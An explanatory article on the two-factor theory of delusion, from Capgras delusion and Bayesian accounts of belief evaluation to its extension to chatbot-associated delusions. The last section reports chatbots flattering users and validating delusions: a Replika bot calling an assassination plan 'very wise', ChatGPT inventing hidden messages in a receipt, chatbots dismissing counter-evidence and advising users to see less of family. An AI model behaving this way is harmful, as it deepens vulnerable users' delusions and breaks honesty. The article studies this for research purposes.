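# The two-factor theory of delusion and delusions reinforced by chatbots

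## What the two-factor theory says about delusions

The two-factor theory holds that two things have to go wrong before a person becomes deluded. One brings a strange idea to mind, and the other stops the person from rejecting it. The theory belongs to cognitive neuropsychiatry, which explains psychiatric symptoms by identifying which parts of normal mental processing have broken down and which still work. The psychologists Max Coltheart and Robyn Langdon began developing the theory in Australia in the late 1990s with the philosopher Martin Davies and the clinical neuropsychologist Nora Breen. Ryan McKay joined them later.

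The theory has a new use in the study of delusions reinforced by chatbots. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites almost 300 cases, documented by the Human Line Project, in which long exchanges with a chatbot left users highly confident of outlandish beliefs. The press calls this "AI psychosis". One commonly suspected cause is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) attributes this tendency to training: developers typically tune chatbots towards responses that users rate well and that keep them engaged, so the chatbots seldom contradict anyone. Half of the two-factor theory concerns the stage at which a person checks a strange idea and should reject it, and a chatbot that seldom disagrees might do harm at that stage. The fullest statement of the theory dates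 from 2011, years before such chatbots existed, so applying it to them means extending it.

### Delusion and related terms

The best-known definition of a delusion comes from the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. Under this definition, a delusion is a false belief, based on incorrect inference about external reality, that a person firmly holds despite what almost everyone else believes and despite obvious proof to the contrary. Beliefs that are ordinary in the person's culture, such as articles of religious faith, are exempt. The manual's current edition keeps this definition in its glossary and elsewhere describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence" (Sullivan-Bissett, 2024, *Delusion*).

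Coltheart, Langdon and McKay, in *Delusional Belief* (2011), raise several objections to the definition. The most awkward part is the requirement that the belief be false. A man with a delusion of jealousy may have a wife who is in fact unfaithful, and he is still deluded if he has no good grounds for his certainty. Some delusions, such as the belief that an invisible agent controls one's every move, also can't be refuted by any observation. They also object to the cultural exemption. For the purposes of theory, they would count any wildly implausible belief as a delusion if people form and maintain it in the way typical of delusions, however many people share it. Most of these problems disappear if a delusion is defined as a belief that is held with unwarranted certainty and resists strong evidence against it.

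An over-valued idea is an unreasonable belief that a person holds less firmly than a delusion. Coltheart and colleagues compare it to a passionate religious or political conviction and note that people who have one can typically still function. Psychosis is a broader term for mental illness in which someone loses touch with reality. Delusions are its core feature, but it can also involve hallucinations and disordered speech. "AI psychosis" is not a diagnosis. The cases given that name mainly involve beliefs, so "chatbot-associated delusion" is the more exact term for a delusion that begins or worsens in connection with chatbot use.

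Researchers also sort delusions by how many themes they cover. A monothematic delusion concerns a single theme, and the person may otherwise think quite normally. Polythematic delusions cover several unrelated themes. For example, the mathematician John Nash, who had a diagnosis of schizophrenia, believed among other things that he would become Emperor of Antarctica and that his name was really Johann von Nassau. The two-factor theory is primarily a theory of monothematic delusions.

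### Two questions about every delusion

In *Explaining Delusional Belief*, Coltheart reduces explaining any delusion to two questions. What caused the idea to come to the person's mind? And what caused the person to accept it as a belief despite so much evidence against it?

Factor one explains where the delusional idea comes from. It is usually an abnormal experience, and it determines what the delusion is about, so it differs from one delusion to another. Factor two explains why the person accepts the idea. According to the theory, it is an impairment of belief evaluation, the process that checks a candidate idea against evidence and prior knowledge, and it should be much the same in every delusion. Delusions have many causes, as Sullivan-Bissett points out, but researchers call a cause a "factor" only if it is itself abnormal and helps to explain why a particular person formed or kept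 a particular belief.

### Capgras delusion

The theory's standard example is Capgras delusion, the belief that an impostor has replaced someone close, often a spouse. Ellis and Lewis (2001) describe a British teacher, Alan Davies, who came to believe after a car crash that his wife had died in it and that the woman living with him was someone else. He successfully sued the other driver for the distress. People with the delusion can still recognise faces, since they see that the supposed impostor looks exactly like the person they know.

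A familiar face normally produces a bodily response as well as conscious recognition. Some people with prosopagnosia, the inability to recognise faces after brain damage, still show the bodily response to faces they can no longer identify. In 1990 the psychologists Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young proposed that Capgras delusion is the mirror image of this condition, with conscious recognition intact and the bodily response missing.

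The prediction can be tested by measuring how well the skin conducts electricity. When a person becomes more aroused, sweat rises in the ducts of the hand and conductance increases, even if no sweat reaches the surface. Researchers apply a small voltage between two fingers and look for a peak in conductance one to five seconds after a face appears. In most people, the peak is considerably larger for a familiar face than for an unfamiliar one.

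Ellis, Young, Quayle and colleagues (1997), in *Reduced autonomic responses to faces in Capgras delusion*, measured this response in five people with the delusion, five middle-aged members of the public, and five psychiatric patients who were taking similar antipsychotic drugs and whose delusions did not involve mistaken identity. Both comparison groups responded more strongly to famous faces than to unknown ones. The Capgras patients did not, although they could identify every famous face in the experiment. They responded normally to loud tones, so the fault seemed to lie in the connection between recognising a face and responding to it, rather than in their bodily responses in general.

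Five patients is a small sample, but other researchers have found the same thing. William Hirstein and V. S. Ramachandran reported it in 1997 in a man who believed his parents were impostors when he saw them but accepted them as his parents when they telephoned. A decade later, Brighetti and colleagues confirmed it with the faces of a patient's relatives, which matters because the delusion is about them.

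### From a missing response to "this is not my wife"

A missing skin response is not yet an idea about impostors. The theory bridges the gap with abductive inference, which is reasoning from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it if true. Coltheart and colleagues take its form from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. With D for the surprising fact and P for the hypothesis, it runs:

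- D has occurred, and it is surprising.
- If P were true, D would be only what one should expect.
- So there is some reason to suspect that P is true.

For a man with Capgras delusion, D is the absence of the usual response to a woman who looks just like his wife, and P is "this woman is not my wife". Strangers do not produce a strong response, so its absence would be unsurprising if she were a stranger. Coltheart and colleagues therefore call the inference legitimate, meaning only that P, if true, would lead one to expect D. P may still be implausible or even impossible, because abduction only supplies candidates for belief, which are judged afterwards.

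*From the internal lexicon to delusional belief* (Coltheart, 2014) presents this as the ordinary way people acquire new beliefs. People constantly use what they believe to predict what will happen next. A failed prediction sets off a search for hypotheses that would explain the failure. The search usually produces several, and people have to choose among them through belief evaluation.

The authors are attracted to the idea that this choice follows Bayesian principles, that is, the rules of probability for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. In its simplest form the rule is:

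odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other. To use invented numbers, suppose a missing response is a hundred times more probable if the woman is an impostor than if she is the wife, and the odds of an impostor were one to a million beforehand. The missing response raises those odds to one to ten thousand. A person whose belief evaluation works properly should still dismiss the impostor idea, even before hearing what the wife has to say.

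### Why one factor is not enough

An older and simpler theory has only one factor, an abnormal experience. William James wrote in 1890 that many delusions are theories that patients invent to explain their bodily sensations. The psychologist Brendan Maher developed this idea in a 1974 paper, later published in French as *Pensée délirante et désordre perceptif* (2020). Maher argued that nobody had shown that deluded people reason differently from anyone else. In his view, they differ in having a puzzling experience, which they explain with the same kind of reasoning that scientists and other people use.

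Coltheart and colleagues accept Maher's account of where the delusional idea comes from, but they argue that if a missing bodily response were enough, everyone who lacked it would have Capgras delusion. In *Double Dissociation between Overt and Covert Face Recognition*, Tranel, Damasio and Damasio (1995) studied four patients with damage on both sides of the brain to the ventromedial frontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. All four recognised familiar faces normally, but none showed a larger skin response to them than to unfamiliar faces. Capgras patients also lack this larger response, but these four patients were not deluded.

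Coltheart and colleagues think the missing response contributes to the delusion, because the delusion's content fits it so well. They infer that the missing response prompts the idea in both groups, that the ventromedial patients reject the idea, and that the Capgras patients must have a further impairment that keeps them from rejecting it. Ellis and Lewis had also allowed that the abnormal experience might not be enough and that damage to a second stage might be necessary.

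*Intensity of Experience* (2018), which defends Maher, reports another objection to him from two-factor theorists. They argue that even if the impostor idea explains the one odd experience, adopting it is irrational given everything else the patient experiences and believes. The wife looks right and protests that she is not an impostor, and friends and doctors vouch for her.

The argument from the ventromedial patients is the main support for a second factor. If the two groups have the same experience, which some defenders of Maher dispute, then something else must account for the difference between them. The comparison does not show what that is, so the hypothesis that it is a fault in belief evaluation needs separate evidence.

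### A procedure for other delusions

Coltheart and colleagues intend the theory to cover more than Capgras delusion, and they give a four-step procedure for applying it to any monothematic delusion:

1. Find, or at least propose, an impairment that would give the patient an abnormal experience in need of explanation.
2. Show that the delusional belief is a legitimate abductive inference from that experience.
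3. Look for people who have the same impairment and no delusion. Their existence is what justifies adding a second factor.
4. Look for damage or abnormality in the patient's right lateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the side of the frontal lobe.

They work through five further delusions in this way. The table gives the first three steps for each.

| Delusion | Abnormal experience | Idea that would explain it | People with a similar impairment but no delusion |
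|---|---|---|---|
| Fregoli: people I know are following me in disguise | Strong bodily response even to strangers' faces | These strangers are people I know | A patient with left-hemisphere damage who found strangers' faces highly familiar |
| Cotard: I am dead | No bodily response to anything | I am dead | Patients with pure autonomic failure |
| Mirrored-self misidentification: the person in the mirror is a stranger | The reflected face matches no face in memory, or the mirror seems to be a window | That is someone else | Patients with impaired face perception, or with the same trouble with mirrors |
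| Somatoparaphrenia: this limb is not mine | A paralysed left limb does not move at will | The limb belongs to someone else | Many patients with left-sided paralysis |
| Alien control: someone else moves my body | The felt movement does not cancel against the expected one | Someone else moved my arm | A patient who gets no sensory feedback from movement |

Some entries have more evidence than others. The authors acknowledge that the abnormal experiences they propose for Fregoli and Cotard delusions are speculative. They add that skin-conductance tests could refute either account. For example, the Cotard account would be refuted if a Cotard patient responded normally to arousing sights and sounds. The account of mirrored-self misidentification has more support because Breen and colleagues examined in detail two patients whose different impairments had led to the same delusion. One had trouble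 perceiving faces. The other treated mirrors as windows, and when an examiner held an object over his shoulder, he tried to get it by reaching into the mirror.

Step four is the weakest part of the procedure. The authors write that current evidence "suggests" a link between factor two and the right lateral prefrontal cortex. Coltheart (2015) later described the impairment as "perhaps always" associated with damage to a specific part of that region. The evidence for individual delusions is often less precise. Tests on the two mirror patients pointed to the right hemisphere but could not locate the fault within it. For somatoparaphrenia and alien control, the authors predict what brain scans should show but cite no scans that confirm it. They also expect belief evaluation to depend on a circuit with several parts, so damage elsewhere could disrupt the prefrontal region. That is reasonable,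 but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a deluded patient with a healthy right prefrontal cortex might have damage elsewhere in the circuit.

### Impaired but not abolished

A man with Capgras delusion may believe that an impostor has replaced his wife and still be sensible about everything else. But if deluded people cannot evaluate beliefs properly, they might be expected to hold many odd beliefs, because odd ideas occur to everyone and belief evaluation is supposed to reject them.

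Coltheart and colleagues reply that the patient's belief evaluation is impaired but not abolished. He can still dismiss an odd idea that occurs to him once and goes away. But the idea that his wife is an impostor occurs to him again every time he sees her, because each time the expected response is missing and the same idea would explain it. They propose that only an intact system can keep resisting an idea that recurs in this way.

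As evidence that the belief evaluation system still partly works, they cite a temporary remission in somatoparaphrenia. When a clinician puts cold water into the patient's left ear, a standard test of the balance system, the patient can agree for some hours that the paralysed limb is their own before the delusion returns. The cold water activates the right hemisphere, including part of the prefrontal region that they connect with factor two. They argue that if belief evaluation had gone altogether, no amount of activation could have restored it. But the water may have weakened the abnormal experience as well as strengthening the patient's ability to judge it, because one of the reports they cite, by Rode and colleagues in 1992, describes a partial remission of the paralysis along with the delusion.

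The same idea explains why a delusion can come and go when the brain damage behind it is permanent. Coltheart had described two people with Capgras delusion who sometimes identified their relatives correctly and at other times called them strangers or impostors. The proposed explanation is that family, friends and clinicians argue with the patient. They might ask how the woman knows so much about the patient's past if she isn't his wife, and why everyone else thinks she is. Such questions can make the patient suspicious or even violent, but they can also supply enough contrary evidence for a weakened system to reject the belief. Once the patient gives it up, the people around him see no need to keep arguing, so they stop supplying counter-evidence. The delusion then comes back because the bodily response is still missing.

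Coltheart and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation, but they cite no study that tracked whether the strength of the belief changed with how much relatives argued. This part of the theory is still important for understanding chatbots, because it implies that the strength of a delusion depends partly on what other people say to the patient.

Cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that helps people examine their own thoughts, fits the account for the same reason. If a patient with brain damage had no working belief evaluation left, it would be hard to explain how conversation could relieve the resulting delusion, but if some remains, a therapist can help the patient use it. The therapist starts with peripheral questions, such as how other people could control someone's thoughts, or whether a surgeon could really implant a microchip without the patient's knowledge. They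 may then look up the facts together and weigh other explanations. This is slower and more collaborative than a relative's protest, but in the theory's terms it has a similar effect because it adds evidence against the belief and brings alternatives to mind.

The 2011 paper offers a less certain explanation of why Capgras delusion usually concerns close family. Acquaintances' faces should also produce a weaker response than they once did, but the paper's best suggestion is that the shortfall is too small in their case to prompt the impostor idea. In *What is Capgras delusion?*, Coltheart and Davies (2022) widened the category to include similar beliefs about acquaintances, familiar voices, pets and personal possessions. They attribute all of these to a weak bodily response to something familiar, but maintain that the response alone cannot produce a delusion.

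### How far the theory reaches

Coltheart and colleagues claim to explain monothematic delusions, or at least those that plainly depend on a neuropsychological impairment. They leave open whether the theory also covers delusions of persecution and of reference, in which people believe that others mean them harm or that ordinary events carry a special message for them. This gap is large because these were the most common delusions in a World Health Organization study of 1,379 people in ten countries who were seeking help for the first time with signs of schizophrenia. About half of the sample had them. Coltheart and colleagues also suggest that the theory need not require brain damage for either factor. That possibility matters for chatbot users because few of them are likely to have a brain injury.

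Some proponents of the two-factor theory offer three conjectures about polythematic delusions. A patient might have several abnormal experiences at once, each suggesting a different idea. This could happen in schizophrenia, which affects many mental functions. Belief evaluation might also be so badly damaged, as in some dementias, that the patient accepts almost any passing idea. Or a single experience might be so ambiguous that many hypotheses would explain it, and a severely impaired system might accept several of them where a healthy one would choose one. These proponents call all three conjectures speculative and report no tests of them.

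## What the second factor is, and whether delusions need it

"Impaired belief evaluation" is a vague description of the second factor. A person might misjudge how likely an idea was in the first place, or fail to change their mind when new evidence arrives, and either fault could leave them believing a strange idea. Since 2010, proponents of the two-factor theory have offered three more precise versions. Critics argue that delusions need no second factor.

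### Failing to revise the belief

In *Abductive inference and delusional belief*, Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton (2010) argue that a man with Capgras delusion reasons correctly at first. In their example, he initially thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that the woman in front of him is a stranger and not his wife. The missing bodily response is 999 times more probable if she is a stranger than if she is his wife. By Bayes' rule, she is then about ten times more likely to be a stranger than his wife, so he believes she is a stranger.

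On this account, he does all this unconsciously. People are not aware of the activity of their autonomic nervous system, which controls automatic bodily responses, so he cannot notice that it has failed to respond to his wife. This is why the account uses the term "abnormal data" rather than "abnormal experience". The first thing he is aware of is the belief that this woman is not his wife.

On this account, he goes wrong only afterwards. Friends vouch for the woman, her ring is engraved with his wife's initials, and she knows things only his wife could know. He ignores this evidence or explains it away, often by inventing differences between the "stranger" and his wife. It is reasonable for him not to expect such evidence. On the account's illustrative figures, a man who is 99% sure that the woman is a stranger should give it a probability of just under 2%. But once he has seen the ring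 and heard his friends, he should change his mind, however surprising the evidence is, and factor two is his failure to do so.

This account has the odd implication that the patients with ventromedial damage, who lack the same bodily response but are not deluded, also believed at first that their spouses were strangers and then dropped the belief. The paper calls this a conjecture and says that no known study supports or contradicts it. It suggests testing the idea by showing such patients their spouses immediately after the brain injury.

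### Neglecting how improbable the idea was

In *Delusional Inference* (2012), McKay objects that a starting probability of 1 in 100 is far too high. At that rate, a man who saw his wife once a day would expect an impostor more than three times a year. McKay repeated the calculation for a man who expects an impostor about once every ten years, which is still often. The probability that the woman is a stranger is then only 21%, so he should keep believing she is his wife.

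McKay's most serious objection concerns timing. If factor two prevents a man from revising his beliefs in response to new evidence, it should also prevent him from responding to the new evidence that started the delusion. He would therefore have to lose the bodily response first, form the belief, and then acquire factor two before anyone could argue with him. A man who could not update his beliefs at all would also be unable to accept that the weather had changed, and McKay knows of no evidence that deluded patients are this rigid.

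Another of McKay's objections is weaker. The response is still missing when friends start to argue, and he asks why its absence would not outweigh their testimony if it has already outweighed the wife's. One answer is that the ring and the shared memories count against the impostor idea, while the wife's claim hardly does, because an impostor would also claim to be her.

McKay proposes instead that factor two is a bias towards "explanatory adequacy". People with this bias give too much weight to how well an idea explains the evidence and too little to how improbable it was beforehand. Tony Stone and Andrew Young had suggested a similar bias in 1997. McKay represents the bias with a number, *x*, between −1 and 1. When *x* is zero, a person follows Bayes' rule. The prior probabilities count for less as *x* rises towards 1, and the evidence counts for less as *x* falls towards −1.

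A very small bias is enough to make the stranger idea probable. With the once-in-ten-years figure, setting *x* to 0.02 raises its probability from 21% to 91%. The bias moves the prior probability 2% of the way towards an even chance, from about 1 in 3,700 to about 1 in 100, which is almost exactly the prior that Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton used. The two accounts therefore agree on the arithmetic of how the belief forms, but disagree about whether someone who starts by giving the stranger idea a 1 in 100 chance is reasoning normally.

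McKay's version avoids the timing problem, and it does not require the ventromedial patients ever to have been deluded. But it doesn't easily explain why a delusion lasts, because a person who neglects prior probabilities should be easily swayed by new evidence, including what friends say.

### Failing to test the idea

The most recent version comes from Coltheart and Davies (2021), in *Failure of hypothesis evaluation as a factor in delusional belief*. They use their eight-step model from *How unexpected observations lead to new beliefs*, which they developed from Peirce's account of abductive inference. At the seventh step, a person compares what a hypothesis predicts with the relevant evidence. For example, if the woman is an impostor, she should not know what happened on the honeymoon. If she does know, the person should reject the idea that she is an impostor. Coltheart and Davies argue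 that deluded people fail at this step in particular.

Like the 2010 account, this one involves a failure to handle evidence against the delusion, but the failure happens before the person adopts the belief. The ventromedial patients could therefore have rejected the impostor idea without ever believing it. The order of the two impairments also matters less, because someone who is already bad at testing ideas can still come up with a new one.

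### The same evidence under different faults

The odds form of Bayes' rule shows what each fault would do. Suppose, for illustration, that the prior odds of an impostor are 1 to 10,000, the missing response favours the impostor idea by 1,000 to 1, and friends' testimony favours the wife by 1,000 to 1.

| How the person reasons | Odds of an impostor after the missing response | Odds after friends vouch for the wife |
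|---|---|---|
| Weighs everything | 1 to 10 | 1 to 10,000 |
| Ignores the prior odds | 1,000 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Ignores the friends | 1 to 10 | 1 to 10 |
| Ignores both | 1,000 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |

A person who weighs everything rejects the idea at once. Someone who ignores the prior odds believes it, but is undecided after hearing from friends. Someone who ignores only the friends never believes it. With these numbers, a lasting delusion requires both faults. But if the missing response favoured an impostor by 100,000 to 1, even someone who weighs everything would believe the idea at first, and ignoring the friends would be enough to preserve it. No one has measured these quantities in a patient, so the arithmetic cannot show which version of factor two is correct. It does show that a fault can explain why people adopt a delusion without explaining why they keep it.

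### Alien-abduction belief

Some people sincerely believe that aliens have abducted them, and they do not seem to have brain damage. The researchers who proposed the two-factor theory use them as their example of how a delusion could arise without such damage.

The belief that one has been abducted by aliens often begins with sleep paralysis, in which a person wakes up still unable to move, as is normal in dreaming sleep. They may also see figures by the bed, hear buzzing or feel that they are floating. The psychologists Richard McNally and Susan Clancy studied ten people who believed aliens had abducted them, and all ten described episodes of sleep paralysis. Abduction would explain such sensations, so the idea is a legitimate abductive inference in the theory's sense.

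But sleep paralysis is common. In a survey of 870 university students, 22.5% had experienced it together with hallucinations, and Coltheart assumes that far fewer people believe they were abducted. McNally and Clancy noticed that the people they studied also held many "New Age" beliefs, for example in astral projection and foretelling the future. In 2011, Coltheart and colleagues proposed that factor two is a predisposition to such beliefs. On this view, people reject the idea that they were abducted unless it fits with many of their other beliefs.

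Sullivan-Bissett (2020), in *Unimpaired abduction to alien abduction*, argues that this example supports a one-factor theory. She agrees that background beliefs and styles of thinking help to determine who comes to believe in an abduction. But she says people normally vary in these ways, and a cause counts as a second factor only if it is abnormal. She points out that oxygen is also necessary for a delusion, but nobody calls it a factor. People who report abductions do score higher than others on measures of absorption in imaginary experiences and of belief in things like telekinesis, but many people with high scores report no abduction. She also cites a review that found no convincing evidence that serious mental illness is more common among people who report abductions.

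Her second argument is that the example forces two-factor theorists to "go disjunctive". Factor two was supposed to be the same in every delusion, but it would now be either an impairment of belief evaluation or a set of ordinary beliefs and habits of thought, depending on the case.

Sullivan-Bissett then extends the one-factor account to Capgras and other monothematic delusions. The obvious objection is that many of these patients have damage to the right prefrontal cortex. She replies that an abnormal brain does not prove abnormal reasoning. The damage might affect patients' reasoning but leave it within the range found among people without delusions. This is possible, but it makes her theory depend heavily on where the normal range ends. She accepts that she has to say where, but argues that two-factor theorists must too, since they call patients' reasoning abnormal.

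In a 2014 interview that she quotes, Coltheart responded that New Age believers have a very unusual belief system and would not become deluded without it. Even if that is true, it shows only that the belief system makes a difference, not that anything is wrong with how these people evaluate ideas. Two people can both apply the odds rule correctly and reach opposite conclusions because they started with different odds. Suppose an episode of sleep paralysis favours abduction by 1,000 to 1 for someone who has never heard of sleep paralysis. A sceptic who starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 ends with 1 to 10 and rejects the idea, while a New Age believer who starts with 1 to 100 ends with 10 to 1 and accepts it.

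An ordinary background belief can therefore explain why one person accepts an idea that another rejects. But a theory that counts such a belief as factor two no longer predicts that all deluded people share an impairment, or that they have damage in a particular part of the brain. It also becomes hard to refute, because two people who reach different conclusions from the same experience will nearly always differ in some background belief. The two-factor theory makes a stronger claim if it reserves factor two for faults in evaluation and treats prior beliefs as a separate influence.

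Background beliefs may not account for the whole difference. In the typical case McNally describes, the person reads about such experiences and sees therapists who endorse the abduction explanation. Under hypnosis, the person may then produce detailed "memories" of what happened on the spaceship. By the time the belief is fully formed, other people have agreed with it and helped produce apparent evidence for it.

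### Prediction errors and the ventromedial patients

Philip Corlett, a psychiatry researcher at Yale, rejects the second factor for a different reason. A prediction error is a mismatch between what the brain expects and what happens, and it normally prompts people to update their beliefs. Corlett and others propose that in psychosis the brain signals prediction errors when it should not, so trivial events seem important and delusions are attempts to make sense of them. This is also a one-factor theory, but unlike Maher's it does not sharply separate abnormal experience from abnormal reasoning, because the same fault disrupts both.

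McKay describes a 2007 experiment in which Corlett and colleagues taught people which foods caused allergic reactions, then scanned their brains while showing them outcomes that confirmed or violated what they had learned. In healthy people, part of the right prefrontal cortex responded more strongly to violations. In patients with delusions, it responded about equally to both, and the difference was smallest in those with the most severe delusions. Two-factor theorists also link delusions to the right prefrontal cortex, so abnormal activity there does not show which theory is right.

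McKay thinks the two approaches are compatible. Factor one might produce a prediction-error signal and factor two might amplify it, causing the bias towards explanatory adequacy. He accepts the unorthodox implication that either factor, if strong enough, might cause a delusion on its own. He and the philosopher Kengo Miyazono later developed a hybrid of the two theories.

In 2019, Corlett's *Factor one, familiarity and frontal cortex* challenged the main evidence for a second factor, and he and McKay debated it on the research blog Imperfect Cognitions. One of Corlett's objections was that the ventromedial patients had broader impairments than a missing response to familiar faces. McKay replied that two-factor theorists already knew this, since Langdon and Coltheart had described those impairments in 2000. Corlett agreed and said the reply had eased some of his concerns, but he did not change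 his mind about the theory.

McKay's reply shows that the theorists had noticed the problem, but does not solve it. The argument for a second factor assumes that the ventromedial patients and the Capgras patients have the same abnormal data. If ventromedial damage weakens bodily responses to many things, a weak response to a spouse might not stand out, and the impostor idea might never arise. The theory associates a general loss of response with Cotard delusion, the belief that one is dead, not Capgras delusion. Two-factor theorists could still use their comparisons for other delusions to support a second factor.

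Prediction-error theories share a difficulty with McKay's account. If deluded people give too much weight to new information, their delusions should be easy to change. *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance* (Lincoln, Romberg and colleagues, 2026) identified 74 models that include some explanation of why delusions last, but only two of them focus on the question. The review describes several attempts to explain why delusions last if new information gets too much weight. One is that people rely too little on their existing beliefs while a delusion is forming, and then too much on the delusion once they have it. Another is that the brain makes up for weak expectations about simple sensations by holding abstract beliefs too strongly. Both proposals in effect add a second fault or a second phase, even though they come from a one-factor tradition.

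### Reasoning biases in patients

Sullivan-Bissett concedes that a reasoning bias would count as a second factor if it were systematically stronger in people with delusions. Psychologists have looked for such biases since the 1980s. In a well-known 1988 study by Huq, Garety and Hemsley, an experimenter drew beads from one of two hidden jars. One held 85 red beads and 15 yellow, and the other held the reverse. Participants could see up to 20 beads before deciding which jar they came from. Deluded participants decided sooner than the comparison groups, and nearly half decided after a single bead.

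Psychologists call this "jumping to conclusions". McKay points out that it does not support his version of factor two, although it appears to. The experimenters did not say how likely each jar was beforehand, so it is natural to assume the jars were equally likely. In that case, one red bead makes the mostly red jar 85% probable, and a person who neglects prior odds gets the same answer as one who follows Bayes' rule. He suggests repeating the task with jars that are not equally likely.

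Halverson, Kittleson and colleagues (2026) tested several biases together in *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience*. They compared 75 people with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders, recruited after a hospital stay for acute psychosis, with 70 people from outside the clinic. The patients jumped to conclusions more and were worse at changing their judgements when new evidence contradicted them. These differences were modest. After adjustment for age and sex, group membership accounted for about 7% of the variation in each, compared with 29% of the variation in verbal learning.

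Patients who wanted less evidence before deciding tended to have lower general cognitive ability, which suggests that jumping to conclusions may partly reflect that lower ability and not a specific bias. Difficulty in updating beliefs was a separate trait, and the only one associated with how firmly patients held their delusions. That fits the versions of factor two that concern evidence against a belief. But the association was weak, and after correction for multiple tests it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.060). It also did not appear on a second questionnaire about a wider range of unusual beliefs, which the researchers analysed for 65 patients. Anxiety, depression and repetitive negative thinking were more closely associated with how much patients' delusions distressed and preoccupied them.

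The study compared patients with healthy people, who presumably had few of the patients' abnormal experiences. A direct test of the two-factor theory would compare people who have the same abnormal experiences, only some of whom are deluded.

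## How an agreeing chatbot could weaken the checking of beliefs

Two-factor theorists usually look for the second factor inside the deluded person. But their theory also gives other people a role, because counter-evidence from relatives and therapists can weaken a delusion. A chatbot that always agreed would do the opposite. The argument that this could feed a delusion has four steps:

1. People check odd ideas partly by discussing them with others.
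2. A sycophantic chatbot confirms ideas that other people would dispute.
3. Some users treat its agreement as the opinion of an independent judge.
4. Some ideas therefore survive that these users would otherwise have rejected.

Various researchers have made claims like these, but combining them in this way extends the two-factor theory. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) summarises eight key works on chatbot-associated delusions, and none of the summaries mentions the theory. The closest precedent is two-factor theorists' work on delusions that one person passes to another.

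### Delusions acquired from other people

In folie à deux, a person with a delusion (the primary) passes it to someone close to them (the secondary). This is a problem for the theory because the secondary may never have had an abnormal experience. In *Folie à deux and its Lessons for Two-Factor Theorists*, Langdon (2013) reanalysed published cases and concluded that most secondaries get the content of the delusion from outside themselves. Those who adopt the belief through ordinary social influence count as deluded only because it then persists abnormally, and some drop it soon after leaving the primary. Langdon suggests they may have trouble setting a belief aside long enough to consider the arguments for and against it.

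Researchers applied the two-factor model to five cases of folie à deux that ended in homicide. In every case, the delusion's content appeared to come from the primary patient, the one who developed it first, and all the patients had some impairment in evaluating beliefs. The causes of the impairment varied. Some secondary patients held the belief so briefly that the researchers suspected motivation rather than brain disease. In most cases, social isolation had made it harder for the patients to evaluate their beliefs critically.

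These cases suggest that someone can acquire a delusion without an abnormal experience and keep it, at least for a while, without brain damage. They also suggest that people rely on others to check their ideas. Five violent cases are weak evidence for that, and isolation can result from a delusion as well as cause one. In *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* (2025), Hudon and Stip argue that lonely people who come to depend on a chatbot have fewer conversations in which someone might contradict them. Augustin and colleagues cite reports that some chatbots have advised users to see less of their family and friends.

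### Who passes the delusion to whom

Several researchers have compared chatbot-associated delusions to folie à deux. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the user states a belief, the chatbot validates it, and the user becomes more confident. The user then states the belief more strongly, and because the chatbot bases its replies on the conversation so far, they move further in the same direction.

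To test this, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model. One copy played an employee who suspected that colleagues had deliberately left them out of a lunch. The other played a chatbot with one of six personalities, ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Over ten turns, paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated user reveals little about human thinking. Because they instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, the simulation also cannot show how often a chatbot would do so without being told to.

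Augustin and colleagues accept the comparison with folie à deux only as a metaphor. In their view, neither side of the conversation starts with a finished delusion and passes it on, and a chatbot has no beliefs to share. The roles can also be mixed, as in one case from their review in which a man asked ChatGPT to search a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. He supplied the suspicion, as the primary would in folie à deux, but ChatGPT then claimed to find references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol.

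Applying the two-factor theory does not require deciding whether the person or the chatbot is the primary. The theory separates where the content came from and why the person accepted it, and the two can have different explanations. The man with the receipt supplied part of the content and the chatbot invented another part, but only the man could believe any of it.

### How often chatbots confirm delusions

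*Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes a man, later judged to be psychotic, who told his Replika companion chatbot that he planned to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot replied, "That's very wise", though nearly any person would have disputed the plan.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) looked for such behaviour more systematically in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected chat logs, 391,562 messages in all, from 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, many of them members of a support group. Where the researchers could identify the chatbot, it was usually OpenAI's GPT-4o. They drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming that a chatbot was sentient, and had another AI model apply them to every message. In a check of 560 items, the model agreed with the majority of human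 raters 77.9% of the time. After allowing for chance, this agreement was only moderate, but the human raters agreed with one another only slightly better.

The paper gives two figures for the share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic, more than 70% in one passage and more than 80% in another. Both probably overstate how often the chatbots agreed with users, because one of the six behaviours counted as sycophancy is summarising what the user has said, which appeared in 36.3% of chatbot messages. It is more telling that 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. One chatbot called a user's idea "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". The chatbots also sometimes dismissed evidence against what the user believed.

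These rates come from conversations that went badly, because the researchers recruited people who reported harm and excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. Augustin and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and found a much lower rate, with severe distortion of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. They also found that users actively sought validation but rarely asked the chatbot to test their beliefs.

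A chatbot could also echo a delusion without making it worse. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, examined this possibility with logs from 19 users, mostly recruited through the same support group. Their statistical model uses earlier messages from both the user and the chatbot to predict whether a message will endorse a delusion, and each message's influence fades over time. The model fitted the logs much better when it allowed the chatbot's messages to influence the user's later ones.

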